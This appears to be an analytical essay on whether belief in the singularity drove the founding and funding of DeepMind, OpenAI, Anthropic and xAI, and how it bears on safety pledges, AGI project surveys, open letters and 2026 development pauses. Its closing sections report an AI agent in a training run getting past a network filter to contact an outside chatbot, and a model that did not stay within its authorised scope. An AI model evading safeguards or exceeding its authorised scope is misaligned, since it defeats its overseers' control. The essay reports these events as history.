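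The best evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. The lawsuit revealed emails that OpenAI's founders wrote years before it was filed, when they didn't know how things would turn out, although many of the emails were pitches. The testimony is less reliable, since the witnesses were recalling events from a decade earlier and Musk was asking for more than $150 billion. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge adopted their finding. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* pointed out that the jurors never ruled on the merits, so the verdict doesn't settle who was right about the founders' motives.

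### The Singularity Summit and DeepMind's first investor

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky was a research fellow, held conferences called Singularity Summits. KurzweilAI's *Intel CTO and Ray Kurzweil Among Visionaries Headlining Singularity Summit 2008* (2008) announced a programme for October 2008 that included Ray Kurzweil, Vernor Vinge, Peter Thiel and Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer. Rattner thought the gap between humans and machines would close by 2050.

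*The Singularity will go mainstream* (Wood, 2008) describes the day's highlights but doesn't mention a talk by Thiel. Rattner listed the breakthroughs he thought would keep Moore's law going until at least 2020. Dharmendra Modha of IBM expected his lab to simulate an entire human brain at full speed by 2018, which did not happen. The journalist John Horgan wrote in *The Singularity Cult* (Horgan, 2025) that he was there as the "token skeptic".

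The economist James Miller told the audience that people who expected something like paradise within 20 or 30 years would avoid long-term investments and wouldn't bother with lengthy training that technology would soon make useless.

The best-known investment to come out of the Summits, Thiel's stake in DeepMind, went against Miller's reasoning. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, took Hassabis to one of the Summits. Yudkowsky met them there and introduced them to Thiel, according to a *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine* on the blog Millicosm. DeepMind was a research company with no product, and a stake in such a company ties up money for about as long as any investment can. Miller's reasoning was sound enough, but a believer could just as well decide to own part of whatever was coming.

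Hassabis spent a year preparing to meet Thiel. Business Insider, citing the New York Times, reported that he talked to Thiel about chess, particularly why a bishop and a knight have different strengths but the same value. Thiel met DeepMind's three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, its first significant investment. The Summit brought Hassabis and Thiel together, but the accounts don't show that Thiel invested because he expected a singularity.

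Another *Book review* of Mallaby's history, on the forum LessWrong, says Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind partly because it was a contrarian bet. According to the review, he had stopped investing by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Someone sure that superintelligence was coming would have had more reason to invest as it became more plausible.

Investors can also fund AGI projects they expect to fail. An investment makes money on average if the chance of success times the payoff exceeds the stake. If Thiel thought that success would turn his $2.25 million into $2.25 billion, any chance above one in a thousand would have justified the investment. He only had to take the idea seriously, which was apparently unusual enough in 2010 to be considered contrarian.

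DeepMind's founders aimed from the start to match human cognitive ability, Fast Company Middle East reported. Mallaby wrote that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". He identified as a pure scientist and wanted to surpass Newton and Einstein, though he also thought a single careful project would be the safest way to build superintelligence. Curiosity could therefore have been enough to make him start DeepMind, but the company also needed money for salaries. He and Legg crossed the Atlantic to find their first investor, which suggests they had few alternatives.

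According to *The control key* (2023), Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind mainly to monitor the company, after Hassabis told him that machines might surpass people and decide to dispose of them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worries about the dangers of AI, also invested, but people sometimes exaggerate his role. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he explained that his fund had missed the first round and ended up with about 1%.

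Belief probably mattered most when DeepMind was sold to Google in 2014. Facebook offered more, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg didn't see AI as more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. He also turned down Musk. Google had credibly promised enough computing power, so Hassabis may have chosen the better-equipped buyer, but a founder who cared only about the price would have sold to Facebook.

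### Singularity University and Kurzweil at Google

Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, who both spoke at the 2008 Summit, founded Singularity University. It teaches executives and entrepreneurs about fast-moving technologies and has never been an AI laboratory. Google hired Kurzweil in 2012 to work on machine learning and language.

Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, described Kurzweil as leading "a confluence of major corporations" towards a radical transformation of society. His job at Google is far from enough to support that claim. Kurzweil had spent decades building machines that read text and recognise speech, which is reason enough for a search company to hire him. Wood noted that Google had also helped to pay for OpenCog, an AGI project, through its Summer of Code programme. But the programme supports student work on open-source software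 of every kind, so the funding is weak evidence of Google's own goals. Better evidence would be a budget or a research plan that Google changed because of Kurzweil's forecasts.

### The quarrel between Page and Musk

Musk testified that he had asked the Google co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. In Musk's account, Page said this would be fine so long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" Musk told the jury, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*.

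This account of a private argument comes from Musk, and it fits badly with something Page said in 2014. Page said he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, because Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity", which Page called a worthy goal (quoted in Fortune, 2023). This suggests that Page cared whether humanity survived. He could have meant the remark about extinction as a provocation, or Musk could remember it as more extreme than it was.

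The accounts also disagree on the date. *The control key* dates the two men's argument to Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in 2013. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) begins its history at another birthday party in Napa Valley, in July 2015, which Page attended. Musk testified that his worries crystallised at a meeting with Page in 2015.

The date matters because the emails show when Musk and Sam Altman began planning OpenAI. On 25 May 2015, Altman asked Musk whether Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman ran, should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". The Tech Emails Files lists this email among the trial documents. On 24 June, Altman proposed a mission, a governance structure and a first team of seven to ten people, and Musk agreed to all of it that night. Musk had therefore already agreed to the plan if Page first used the word in July, whereas if Page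 used it in 2013, two years passed before Musk acted, and he did so by agreeing to Altman's proposal.

A long-running disagreement is a more plausible cause than a single insult. *The control key* reports that Musk often stayed at Page's house and brought up the dangers of AI "almost obsessively" in their late-night conversations. These conversations would have made him receptive when Altman wrote to him. The friendship ended over hiring. Musk testified that Page never spoke to him again after Musk recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever from Google.

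### Why OpenAI's founders built what they feared

Altman's email of May 2015 shows why people who feared AI decided to build it. He had concluded that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

This argument depends on something close to the timing claim, since nobody would hurry to build AGI before Google if it were two centuries away. It doesn't require the desirability claim, and Musk's fear of AI made him more willing to join. An intelligence explosion would strengthen the argument because it might make a short lead permanent, but the argument also works without one if the first company to build AGI would be very powerful.

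It also depended on Google being ahead, which few people disputed. Musk testified that Google then had all the money, all the computers and all the talent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, agreed in pretrial testimony that Google had been by far the dominant company in machine learning around 2015, PC Gamer reported. Google's lead would have given an ordinary competitor the same reason to start a laboratory, but such a competitor wouldn't have made it a non-profit.

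In a private email in February 2016, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk wrote that the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, replied that key ideas were still missing. Musk's email is one of many that OpenAI (2024) published in its own defence, so OpenAI chose which ones readers would see.

By July 2017, Sutskever was more optimistic. He wrote in an email that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use so much computing that, given the right algorithm, there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He wrote that finding the algorithm would take another two to four years, which meant AGI as early as 2023 to 2025. In the same email, he asked for OpenAI's cluster to grow from 600 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used to train AI) to 5,000, and for hardware spending to rise exponentially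 every year after that. He thought AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware.

No other document links a forecast to a budget so directly. Sutskever asked for the chips because he expected AGI within a decade and thought slow computers were holding it back. He also expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, so his forecasts were not reliable, but the AGI forecast still influenced his request.

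It is less clear whether he accepted the self-improvement claim. In a June 2017 update he praised self-play, in which AI agents compete against each other and so always meet opponents of the right difficulty. He wrote that the way to win is to become more and more intelligent, "without bound". This resembles an intelligence explosion, but agents that get better at a game aren't designing their successors. In January 2016 he had also discussed a "hard takeoff", a very fast intelligence explosion, and agreed that OpenAI should share less of its research as AI came closer. This shows that he took the possibility seriously enough to plan for it, but not that he predicted it.

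In September 2017, Sutskever and Greg Brockman were negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company that he wanted to control initially. They wrote to him that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Musk was their most important backer. They probably would not have risked losing him over who would control AGI, which did not exist, unless they thought it might be built.

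But in the same email they admitted that during the negotiation they had let the idea of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. That month Brockman also asked himself in his private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought that accepting Musk's terms would wreck both their freedom to choose and "the economics", according to Fortune (2026). He may have wanted both to protect the world from a dictator and to become a billionaire, and rejecting Musk's terms served both aims.

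Musk's motives were mixed too. *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company* (Hairsine, 2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk had tried to seize control of OpenAI. OpenAI has also complained that in early 2017 Musk had its researchers work on Tesla's self-driving software and then hired one of them. OpenAI is not a neutral source, but if its account is right, fear of a Google monopoly doesn't explain why Musk had a non-profit's researchers work for his car company.

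### Donors, investors and a 2018 email

Donations are better evidence of belief than investments, because a donor doesn't expect the money back. Before OpenAI launched in 2015, Musk urged its founders to announce a $1 billion commitment and offered to cover whatever others didn't provide. He gave at least $38 million. By OpenAI's count, it raised about $135 million as a non-profit, with less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors (Fortune, 2024).

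On the stand, Musk called himself "a fool" for providing "essentially free funding". He also said that he could have started OpenAI as a for-profit and chose not to, according to The Decoder. This is hard to reconcile with his email of 20 November 2015, in which he wrote that the non-profit structure "doesn't seem optimal" and that an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it would probably be better. He still donated the money without receiving shares, and OpenAI says he later declined them several times.

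On 31 January 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk about OpenAI's conversations with possible backers. He said that he and Sutskever could convince "reputable people" that AGI could really happen within ten years, and that those people had an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments. Brockman wanted Musk to support a major expansion, so he had reason to sound confident, but this is still the best documented case of founders using a short timeline to raise money.

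Brockman's account also suggests that belief alone would have raised less money. He said the people he had convinced were willing to give but much keener to invest. The prospect of a return must explain the difference, because the people and the forecast were the same. OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019, with a cap on what investors could earn.

Some early support for AI companies did not depend on belief in a singularity. In September 2016, Microsoft proposed to sell OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million. Its draft terms openly gave business reasons: Microsoft wanted to attract developers to its cloud service and have OpenAI "evangelize" it. Musk said the terms made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the request to evangelize.

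### Recruitment

OpenAI first offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year. DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers when OpenAI launched, so OpenAI raised the salaries by $100,000 the next day and asked the researchers to promise to ignore other offers. They also received small stakes in Y Combinator. According to Brockman's notes from February 2016, Facebook had verbally offered one researcher about $1.25 million a year, and Google was paying another researcher $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock.

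People who turn down that much money have some other motive, but it need not be belief in the singularity. Altman told Musk that the recruits welcomed DeepMind's offers because DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. Mallaby wrote that Sutskever loved OpenAI's respect for engineers. Others may have wanted to work with Sutskever. The size of a pay cut reflects all these attractions combined, and the emails don't show how much each one mattered.

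Scientific curiosity can outweigh a researcher's own fears. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, once told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

The mission also had limits as a recruiting tool. In January 2018 Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool", but admitted that OpenAI was losing people, almost entirely over pay. He wanted it to grow from about 40 employees at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. Finding 900 people who will accept less money for a cause is probably much harder than finding 40.

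### Anthropic and xAI

The motives of Anthropic's founders are less well documented because the trial was not about their company. Several people who had left OpenAI founded it in 2021, and Tallinn led its first large funding round, of $124 million. He invested before Anthropic had a product to sell and had spent years warning about AI, so belief in some form probably mattered to him. It is harder to tell whether belief motivated the founders, who already knew how to build large language models and could have expected to make money from them. Profit would have been reason enough to start a company, but it doesn't explain why they presented it as a safety project. A sceptic could answer that a reputation for safety attracts staff and customers.

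Musk founded xAI in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT had shown that language models could attract a mass market. In court he said that people who want to profit from AI must not control it, or it would end up "killing us all". He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Someone who distrusts every other AI company could still sincerely decide to build his own. But of the four companies, xAI's founding is the easiest to explain without belief in the singularity. By 2023 a rich man with no opinion about the singularity could see a large market for AI, and Musk had also lost a power struggle at OpenAI, the company leading that market.

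### Believers who didn't build, and builders who didn't believe

Belief in the singularity was not enough to make someone pursue AGI. Rattner spoke at a Singularity Summit and gave a date for machines catching up with people, but he did not push Intel towards AGI. His talk was about faster chips, which Intel already made. Thiel lost interest in DeepMind just as deep learning began to work. An AI-written abstract of an article by Hagey (2025) describes how Yudkowsky started out wanting to speed up the singularity and became one of the best-known voices of AI doom. He still expected superintelligence but came to fear it.

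Belief wasn't necessary either. In 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, a Google AI group, had about 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000, when OpenAI had 600. The LessWrong reviewer thought Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, seemed "a bit myopic" about AI's potential in that period, but Google is an imperfect counterexample because its founders had grander ideas about AI and still had influence. Facebook is a better one, because Zuckerberg built a large laboratory and bid more than Google for DeepMind even though, by Hassabis's account, Zuckerberg didn't rank AI above virtual reality. Nvidia is better still, because the processors that made deep learning practical were developed for video games.

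Vinge had predicted this at the 2008 Summit. He said hundreds of thousands of people were bringing the singularity closer, most of them without knowing it, by improving their own products for profit.

These cases are consistent with the claim that belief in the singularity affected who built modern AI, how early and in what kind of organisation. Without Thiel, DeepMind might have started later or not at all. Without Musk's fear of Google, OpenAI would probably not have begun as a charity with tens of millions of dollars from him. But the cases rule out the stronger claim that modern AI exists because some rich people believed in the singularity, and Google and Facebook would still have had their GPUs without that belief.

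### From $2 million to $852 billion

Early funding was small, with Thiel's investment, Musk's $5 million and all the donations to OpenAI totaling less than $150 million. When so few people are willing to fund a laboratory, its existence can depend on one person's unusual opinion.

That stopped being true as the companies grew. In late 2022, Musk told Altman he was disturbed to see OpenAI valued at $20 billion. By May 2026 the valuation was $852 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). xAI was valued at about $97 billion before SpaceX took it over. A valuation is the price of a company's newest shares multiplied by the number of shares. Most of that money never reaches the company, so these figures don't measure spending.

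Investors who buy OpenAI shares at a valuation of $852 billion are clearly paying for future growth, but not necessarily for a singularity. If investors eventually value the company at ten times its revenue, which is still generous, it would need about $85 billion in annual revenue to justify that price. That would be an extraordinary business, but it wouldn't require machines that redesign themselves. Some investors may expect less revenue than that and buy anyway because they think they can sell their shares to someone more optimistic.

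Competition is another reason to spend. Mallaby reports that OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Five months later, Hassabis told him, "This is wartime". A company facing that competition has to buy chips because its rivals are buying them, whatever its leaders believe about the singularity.

Belief in the singularity could still explain why some companies spend more than their sales seem to justify, but while sales are growing this fast, it is hard to tell believers from ordinary optimists. It would be easier to tell them apart if revenue fell for a long time, because investors attracted by sales should then cut back, while people who expect superintelligence within a few years would have a reason to keep spending.

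## How belief relates to safety commitments

A safety commitment is a public promise by a leader or company to test, limit, delay or stop AI development under stated conditions. People who expect an intelligence explosion have a strong reason to make such promises, but also to break them if a rival seems close. Belief in the singularity is therefore not enough to predict how a leader will behave.

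### Why the same belief supports caution and speed

The case for caution starts from the risk of *misalignment*, in which an AI system's goals differ from what its developers intended. A company can correct such a fault in an ordinary software tool after release. But a system that designs its own successor may pass the fault on before anyone notices, and later generations may be too capable for people to correct. The AI researcher David Krueger called it "insane" to hand full control to a self-improving system that isn't clearly aligned, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

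The case for developing AI quickly starts from the same forecast. If a short lead could become permanent, losing to a careless or hostile rival could be worse than almost any accident with a developer's own AI. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States, according to Willison (2026). He also signed an open letter about slowing AI development that summer. These positions may be consistent, because both concerns follow from expecting very powerful AI soon.

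A sincere person can favor either slowing down or racing, depending on how much more dangerous they think a rival's AI would be than their own company's. Suppose, using invented numbers, that slowing down would cut the chance of the company's AI causing a catastrophe by 5 percentage points but raise the chance of a rival getting there first by 30 points. If the rival's AI is 10 points more likely than the company's to cause a catastrophe, slowing down removes 5 points of risk and adds 3 (30% of 10), so it is safer. If the rival's AI is 20 points more likely to cause one, slowing down adds 6 points, so racing is slightly safer.

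In general, slowing down reduces the total risk only if

c > s × r

where c is the cut in risk from the company's own AI, s is the added chance that the rival wins, and r is how much more dangerous the rival's AI would be. The size of the catastrophe doesn't appear because it would multiply both sides. A leader who decides that the danger is extinction and not just a market crash therefore has no new reason to slow down, unless one of the three probabilities changes too. The result depends heavily on how much he distrusts his rivals. Every company can run this calculation and conclude that the others are the careless ones, and they can't all be right.

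The formula leaves out money, prestige and whatever good the AI might do, most of which favour speed. It also leaves out the desirability claim. People who would be content for machines to succeed humanity would see less harm in humans losing control, but might still care a great deal about which machines take over.

If all rivals slow down together, s falls to roughly zero and even a small cut in risk makes slowing down worthwhile. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does. That fits a company that mainly wants to win the market, since it would gain more by racing while its rivals slowed down than by slowing down too. But a company that mainly fears catastrophe would want to slow down once it knew its rivals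 had. Game theorists call that situation an assurance game. A reliable way to check on rivals would be enough to keep that company slow, but a company that mainly wants to win would also have to face penalties for cheating.

### What AGI projects said about safety in 2017 and 2020

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, has produced the broadest data on developers' goals and attention to safety. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, identified 45 active AGI projects. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, searched more widely and found 72. They defined AGI as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, a looser standard than matching humans. The results are now mainly of historical interest because the surveys predate Anthropic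 and xAI. The surveys also exclude projects that worked only on deep learning and did not explicitly say they were trying to build AGI.

Fitzgerald and colleagues sorted each project's goals into six classes, counting only explicit statements by the project or its members. A project could belong to several classes. It was "humanitarian" if it wanted AGI to benefit humanity, "intellectualist" if it wanted to advance knowledge or valued AGI as an intellectual achievement, and "transhumanist" if it wanted AGI to benefit advanced biological or mechanical beings, possibly including the AGI itself. This differs from transhumanism as defined earlier, because a project could qualify by wanting to benefit robots without wanting to alter people.

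Projects counted as "active" on safety if they had dedicated efforts to address AGI's dangers, "moderate" if they acknowledged the dangers but had no such effort, and "dismissive" if they argued that the worries were mistaken. The rest were "unspecified". A project that worked on safety but also ridiculed some safety concerns still counted as active. One example was Susaro, whose leader had called a whole class of doomsday scenarios "logically incoherent" while promising an unprecedented degree of safety in his own systems.

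The table gives the results. The middle column covers the 45 projects from the original survey, classified again under the 2020 rules.

| Class | 45 projects from 2017 | 72 projects from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian goal | 19 | 38 |
| Intellectualist goal | 23 | 26 |
| Transhumanist goal | 2 | 5 |
| Profit goal | 1 | 3 |
| Goal of benefiting ecosystems | 3 | 3 |
| Goal of benefiting animals | 2 | 3 |
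| No goal identified | 10 | 18 |
| Active on safety | 13 | 18 |
| Moderate on safety | 4 | 12 |
| Dismissive of safety | 2 | 4 |
| No position on safety identified | 26 | 38 |

Most of the growth comes from better searching. When Fitzgerald and colleagues searched again for projects active in 2017, they found 70. Three had transhumanist goals and 16 were active on safety. Compared with that revised count, little had changed by 2020.

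Stated goals can be a poor guide to a project's actual aims. In 2020, 45 of the projects were based at for-profit companies, but only three said they wanted to make money. Fitzgerald and colleagues warned that some projects might pursue their own interests while presenting themselves as responsible.

### Were transhumanist projects less careful?

The 2020 appendix classifies every project on both goals and safety, so a reader can compare the five transhumanist projects with the other 67.

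| Stated goal | Active | Moderate | Dismissive | Unspecified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| All other projects | 17 | 12 | 4 | 34 | 67 |

One of the five transhumanist projects (20%) was active or moderate on safety, compared with 29 of the other 67 projects (43%). Five projects are far too few to establish a difference. A random draw of five from all 72 would include at most one active or moderate project about 30% of the time. The other four transhumanist projects, whose engagement with safety was unspecified, may also have worked on it without publishing anything about it.

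The five have little in common. AGI Laboratory, the active one, discussed safety extensively on its ethics page, and its chief research scientist had founded a group called IAmTranshuman. NDEYSS was a GitHub project that aimed for mind uploading and "digital immortality". Brain2Bot wanted to build AI companions with "heart & soul". SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI programs, described itself as being "for the People (and the Robots!)".

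Paul Rosenbloom, the leader of the university project Sigma, said in a 2013 interview that he saw no real long-term choice but to take the ethical high ground, even if people were eventually superseded. In the same interview he questioned whether superhuman general intelligence was possible. He seems to have been willing to accept successors that he doubted anyone could build, so classifying a project as transhumanist is not evidence that its leader believes in a singularity.

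Humanitarian goals were somewhat more clearly associated with attention to safety. Of the 20 projects whose only stated goal was to benefit humanity, 11 were active or moderate on safety, compared with four of the 11 whose only stated goal was knowledge. These groups are small too, and a company that wants to appear benevolent has good reason to mention both humanity and safety on its website.

### Projects are not leaders

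These counts can't show how many AI leaders hold a belief, partly because one person can run several projects. Ben Goertzel led both SingularityNET, which had a transhumanist goal and no identified position on safety, and OpenCog, which was active on safety and had no identified goal. Counting projects treats him as two developers with different attitudes, whereas counting leaders would record one person who held transhumanist goals and worked on safety.

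A project's stated goals can also differ from its leader's views. Eray Özkural, who led the Omega project, had co-founded a Facebook group called "Scientific Transhumanism" and dismissed AGI risk as a "schizophrenic delusion". Omega had no stated goal, so it doesn't count as transhumanist. Classifying Omega and OpenCog as transhumanist based on their leaders' records would change the results considerably, since two of the seven projects in that group would then be active on safety and one dismissive.

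The counts also give every project equal weight regardless of size, so NDEYSS counts as much as OpenAI. Thirty of the 72 projects had roughly five full-time staff or fewer, and some appeared to be one person's hobby, while the largest had more than a hundred people.

The survey gives early, independent grades to a few large companies. It rated OpenAI active on safety because safe AGI was part of its mission and it collaborated on safety research with DeepMind. It rated Facebook's AGI project, CommAI, moderate. OpenAI had people working on safety in 2020, so the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 doesn't make its grade wrong. But the grade measured effort and public statements, not whether OpenAI could control its systems.

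Fitzgerald and colleagues thought a dangerous race might be avoidable because most of the large projects were in the United States or allied countries and shared broadly humanitarian goals. Those shared goals were not enough to prevent a race. Six years later, employees of several leading companies said publicly that competition made it very hard for any one company to slow down.

### What leaders signed and what they declined

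Open letters are better evidence about individuals because each person decides whether to sign. But a signature only shows support for what that letter proposes, and the proposals in three well-known letters were very different.

| Statement | Request | Immediate cost to AI companies | AI company heads among the best-known signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk, 2023 | Make reducing the risk a global priority | None | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis |
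| Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibit its development until two conditions hold | Any company trying to build it would have to stop | None |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US support for an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace | None | Amodei |

The 2023 letter was a single sentence that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It had more than 350 signatories, according to the New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. The list in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* includes Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, two co-founders of xAI, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Inflection AI. No Meta executive had signed, according to *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement of the letter.

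Signing that letter commits a person to taking extinction seriously, but not to predicting a date or an intelligence explosion. Someone could sign because they see a 2% chance of a disaster in 2090. Signing also doesn't oblige a company to change anything.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that the October 2025 letter, with over 50,000 signatories, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Such a prohibition would have required companies to change a lot. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described an unusual mixture of scientists and public figures, including the political strategist Steve Bannon. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, also named Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak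 and the businessman Richard Branson near the top of its announcement (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). None of the people it singled out ran a leading AI company. Altman and Amodei probably did not sign, since the organiser would have been unlikely to leave them out.

Competition can't fully explain why those men would decline to sign. A prohibition that applied to everyone would remove the fear of falling behind, which is the main reason companies give for not slowing down alone. The men could still object that no one knows how to enforce such a ban, particularly in China, and that an unenforced ban would stop only the companies that obeyed it. They could also think that they can build superintelligence safely, or want to be the people who build it.

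### "Pacing the Frontier"

The 2026 letter addresses enforcement, stating that the world lacks the "technical and governance tools" to control the pace of AI progress and asking the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The letter, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, warns of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will grow faster than people can understand or control them, but it doesn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

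The letter appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved that day, includes 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the 1,134, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total had risen to 1,324 by early August, according to Willison, who also named Sutskever as a signatory.

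Almost half of the launch-day signatories worked at Anthropic, although Google and Meta are far larger companies. This could mean that people who fear an intelligence explosion prefer to work at Anthropic, or that working there makes people fear it. Employees may also have felt safer signing because Amodei and several of his co-founders had signed.

Amodei was the only chief executive of a large AI company near the top of the list of signatories. OpenAI's chief scientist, its chief research officer and Meta's chief scientist for AI also signed. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI development, and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. This support would not show up in a count of signatures, but it may matter more than a signature.

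The signatories also disagreed with each other in comments collected in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam wrote that he didn't know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

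Leo Gao of OpenAI was much blunter. Axios quoted him comparing the coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and saying that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. His comment passes the retraction test for the self-improvement claim, but the letter doesn't, because someone can see a real risk of runaway progress and still think it unlikely. Its 1,324 signatories therefore shouldn't be counted as singularity believers just because they signed.

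### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

Companies give up nothing under a safety commitment until its conditions are met. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for AI companies to halt work together, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the company that would have to pause is usually the one that decides which capabilities are dangerous enough.

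In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The promise depends on a timeline, since a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

Amodei's January 2025 forecast pointed to 2026 or 2027, but OpenAI kept competing with Anthropic. OpenAI could argue that it didn't accept the forecast, that Anthropic didn't share its values, or that Anthropic was no closer to AGI than OpenAI was. The last argument is good, because OpenAI's promise to stop competing applies only if somebody else is about to reach AGI first. But the promise doesn't require any company to stop when several are running close together, which may be the most dangerous kind of race.

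### Anthropic drops a pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic could have given up its safety pledge without becoming less worried, and without any change in Amodei's beliefs. In the formula above, s is small when a company has a large lead, because it can slow down without much chance of a rival overtaking it. In a close race s is large, and a company that thinks its rivals are reckless may conclude that pausing alone would increase the danger.

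The change is therefore consistent, but not necessarily wise. The new condition excuses Anthropic from pausing in a close race, when companies have the most reason to cut corners. A pledge that applies only when a company has a comfortable lead is also much easier to keep.

Four months later, on 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. In September, Amodei went further in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on the speed of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whether or not anyone else did. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

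Anthropic was willing to accept outside inspection even if other AI developers did not, though inspection takes staff time and means giving up some secrecy. But it wanted other developers to slow down too before it accepted a slower pace, which could make it lose the race.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI had promised to pause development of any model that reached the "critical" level of its risk scale until it could build better controls. After the Hugging Face attack, several outside experts thought one of OpenAI's systems may have reached that level. OpenAI hadn't confirmed this when Nolan wrote in late July, but it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. Axios reported that Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

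In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI explained that it had paused only reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for models it meant to deploy, and that this pause lasted two weeks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the critical level for cybersecurity. Two days later the company began releasing the model with restrictions on its hacking abilities.

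OpenAI can argue that it kept its promise, because it paused, strengthened its controls and then continued. But on 20 September, soon after OpenAI had judged those controls good enough, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI then paused most other work that involved tool use by its most capable models. Reuters reported that it also shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

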